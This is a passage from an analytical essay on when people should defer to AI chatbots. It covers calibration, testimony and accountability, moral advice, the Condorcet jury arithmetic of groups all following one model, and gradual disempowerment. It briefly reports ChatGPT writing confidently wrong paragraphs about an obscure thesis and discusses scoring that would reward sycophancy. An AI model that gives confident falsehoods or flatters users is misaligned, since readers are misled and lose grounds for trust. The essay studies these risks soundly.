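Magnus illustrates the problem with calibration using ChatGPT's answers about an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. When Magnus asked about the thesis directly, ChatGPT said it had no information. When Magnus first asked about a well-known related argument, ChatGPT often answered well, but it then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis that were often badly wrong. Someone who had tested ChatGPT on the well-known argument would therefore have trusted it on the thesis, where it was unreliable.

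That example involved a version of ChatGPT available in 2023, and many chatbots now search for sources and link to them. Magnus's point about truth is also weaker than it seems, since a barometer can be reliable without any concern for the weather. Sampling can help too, because when two chatbots contradict each other, the user learns that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

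Establishing a track record is the harder problem. Magnus notes that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the subject and wording of the question, and that its developer may change the model between conversations. Duede goes further, arguing that past success, whether of deep learning in general or of a particular model, cannot by itself justify believing that a model is reliable. That seems too strict for a model tested repeatedly on the kind of question the user is asking, but few users of a general chatbot know of any such test.

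### Who stands behind the answer?

Some people object to citing chatbots even if their answers are accurate. According to the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a person who asserts something stakes their reputation on it. Others can ask what they meant, check whether the claim fits their other views, and trust them less next time if it was wrong. They can also trace the claim to its source. In the essay's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If David learns that Carol and Bob both relied on Eve, he has one witness instead of two. A chatbot's answer often blends unnamed sources, so nobody can trace it like this.

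The essay's conclusion doesn't depend on whether AI has a mind. Even if a model could testify, its text would not be the testimony of the person who posted it. According to the essay, it would be better to see that person's prompt, which at least shows something they thought.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output alone gives nobody a reason to believe it. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat an assertion as a commitment that the speaker must be prepared to defend. They conclude that a machine cannot assert anything, because nobody can hold it responsible for a commitment. On their view, a human has to vouch for the output, and if that person is challenged, "the machine said so" is an excuse but doesn't justify the claim. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a related problem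 for researchers, who have to trust work they cannot personally check. Philosophers of science widely hold that such trust requires someone accountable.

The obvious reply is that people rightly trust instruments that assert nothing. A thermometer reading of 39°C, for example, is good reason to believe one has a fever. Sparrow and Flenady discuss Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby because the squawk reliably accompanies red things, even though the parrot doesn't understand the words. But the listener is responsible for that inference, and people who use instruments usually depend on others' word that the instruments work. Both sides accept that reliable output can support a belief, but they disagree about whether a human must always take responsibility for it.

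The source of a claim matters less when people can check the claim for themselves. The University of Kent paper *Learning from AI's Bullshit* contrasts a remark about a Monet painting with a friend's claim to have slept for three hours. Someone can look at the painting to see whether the remark is right, even if the speaker didn't care whether it was, but they can't observe how long the friend slept. Someone who defers to an AI relies on the source, as they would with the friend's claim, even when they could check.

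Suppose a landlord writes an argument for keeping a tenant's deposit and sends it to the tenant as ChatGPT's opinion. If ChatGPT is an instrument, trusted for its record as a thermometer is, that record gives the tenant no reason to believe an argument ChatGPT did not produce. If accountability is what matters, the landlord has made an assertion while hiding who should answer for it. Sparrow and Flenady worry that AI can prevent people from attributing testimony to the humans responsible, and someone who passes off their own view as an AI's does this deliberately.

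Only one of the two objections applies if the hidden author is reliable. A housing lawyer who is right as often as ChatGPT could post advice under ChatGPT's name without making readers any less accurate, but readers could not question the lawyer or trust them less after a mistake. If ChatGPT did write the answer, its record is relevant, but there may be nobody willing to defend the answer. In both cases, even a reader who trusts ChatGPT completely has to trust the poster's word that ChatGPT wrote the text.

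### Facts and values

Some disagreements mix questions of fact with questions of value. Whether a city should introduce rent control depends on how it would affect rents and house building, and on how much the interests of present tenants should count against those of people still looking for a home. An AI with a good record on economic questions may deserve deference on the factual question, but that record doesn't show that it weighs people's interests correctly.

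People do seem warier of AI on moral questions. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* (2025) describes four preregistered studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. They also trusted advisers of either kind less when the advice was utilitarian, such as harming some people to benefit a larger number, or helping a larger number of strangers instead of people closer to home. They expected AI to give such advice more often than humans.

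Even when participants agreed with an AI's decision, they expected more future disagreement with it than with a human. They may have thought it had reached the right answer for reasons they didn't share. If so, a few answers that people agree with would improve an AI's reputation less than a person's. The studies measured trust, though, and people can follow advice from a source they rate poorly.

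People may respond differently when they are reluctant to judge. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a colleague known for selfishness. In the first, most participants rated the refusal as close to neutral. They then saw a manager call it good or bad, and whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference to how far they accepted the judgement.

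In the second experiment, participants saw a human manager and an AI manager disagree about a refusal. They preferred the AI's judgement when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it, but had no clear preference when the positions were reversed. The researchers suggest that a human who approves may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI may seem to apply a rule, but they did not measure this. The preference for the AI was one positive result among several comparisons, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, people who want to excuse harsh behaviour would have a reason to present the excuse as an AI's.

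The deeper problem with moral advice is that nobody can measure how often it is right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, anyone can check whether it rained on about 70 of them, but no later event shows whether it was wrong to lie to a dying parent. If there are no moral facts, an adviser has nothing to be reliable about, and if there are, people have no agreed way to find out what they are.

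The available substitutes for a moral answer key all have problems. Scoring an AI by whether it agrees with most people would reward it for repeating their prejudices, and a majority in many societies once accepted slavery. Scoring it by whether it agrees with the user would reward sycophancy, and could show it to be trustworthy only on questions where the user needed no advice. Moral philosophers disagree, so their verdicts don't provide an answer key either.

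Testers can look for signs of bad advice by checking whether an AI gets the relevant facts right, whether it changes its verdict when two people in a dispute swap roles, and whether people still endorse its advice a year later. An adviser that fails these tests deserves less trust, but a consistent and well-informed one could still have bad values. On moral questions, it is therefore safer to assess an AI's arguments than to defer to its verdict.

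### When everyone consults the same adviser

Deference that makes each person more accurate can make a group less accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that at least 51 are right is:

Σ<sub>*k*=51</sub><sup>101</sup> C(101, *k*) × 0.6<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.4<sup>101−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.98

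Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people are right. On average about 61 people are right, with a standard deviation of about five, so the number rarely falls below 51. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument for majority voting in 1785.

If all 101 people follow one AI model that is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises by 30 percentage points. But they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is also right only 90% of the time, and is wrong five times as often as before. The table shows what happens if only some of them follow the model, assuming its mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

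| People who follow the model | Average person is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 99% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 30 | 69% | 90% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

The group is more accurate if a few people follow the model, because the model's judgement deserves more weight than one person's. But if 30 people in a group of 101 follow it, then when the model is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 71 people are right, which happens about 3% of the time. The model then effectively decides the vote, although most people still judge for themselves. Each person still becomes more accurate by following the model, so people have an incentive to keep relying on it beyond the level that is best for the group.

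The 98% figure assumes that people judge independently, but people who read the same newspapers and went to similar schools often make the same mistakes. Suppose that on some questions all 101 people rely on the same rumour, which is right 60% of the time, and that they judge independently on the rest. If they rely on the rumour for half of the questions, the majority is right only about 79% of the time. If they rely on it for more than about 21% of questions, the majority would be right more often if everyone followed the model. The harm from deferring therefore depends on how independent people's judgements were beforehand.

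Using different models could also restore some independence. If the 101 people divide almost equally among three models, each right 90% of the time and with unrelated mistakes, each person is still right 90% of the time and the majority about 97%. Real models share training data, so the benefit would be smaller. As another safeguard, people could record their own view before they consult an AI. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* makes a related case for using AI to support argument among many human intermediaries, because relying on a central AI risks overconfidence in a fallible authority.

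This matters in elections, on juries and in science, where a group depends on its members to catch one another's mistakes, but not for a purely private decision, such as whether to see a doctor about a rash.

### Sensible choices and lost influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and participation. If AI can supply much of what people now contribute, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs. Replacing people with AI may make sense to each company, agency or person that does it, and those who refuse may fall behind competitors. Losses in one area can also make it harder for people to resist in another, for example if companies use wealth created by AI to influence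 politics.

Deference is only part of this argument, which is mostly about AI replacing human labour and decision-making. The voting example supports one step in the argument, that people who each have good reason to follow a model can together give up control of the outcome. Whoever trains the model or sets its instructions then has more influence than any voter. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by researchers at Google, cites evidence that AI models already affect people's political beliefs, choice of words and cognitive abilities.

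The example does not show that the loss would be permanent. The 101 people could go back to judging for themselves if they noticed the problem and still knew how. The disempowerment would last only if people also lost the skill or the will to judge independently, or if institutions stopped depending on their decisions. Either change would be much larger than an influence on vocabulary.

There is also a good case for AI advisers that people could trust more than today's commentators. People already defer to columnists, podcasters and business strategists, many of whom owe their audience more to confidence and marketing than to accuracy. They seldom make enough precise predictions for anyone to measure their accuracy, but researchers can put the same 1,000 forecasting questions to several AI systems and publish the results. If a system gets 90% of them right, the margin of error is about two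 percentage points. A columnist who makes ten checkable predictions a year would take a century to make 1,000.

Testers would have to use events that happened after developers trained the system, so that it could not have learned the answers, and retest it after major updates. An adviser that passed could help people foresee the consequences of policies, including policies that reduce their own influence. People could adopt it gradually, starting with subjects on which it had proved reliable. They could rely on it without fully understanding it, as they now rely on engineers without understanding every circuit.

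More accurate AI advisers would give people more reason to follow the same one. If a model were right more than 98% of the time, a group that followed it on every question would be at least as accurate as 101 independent voters. But every vote in the group would still depend on how the developer had trained the model.
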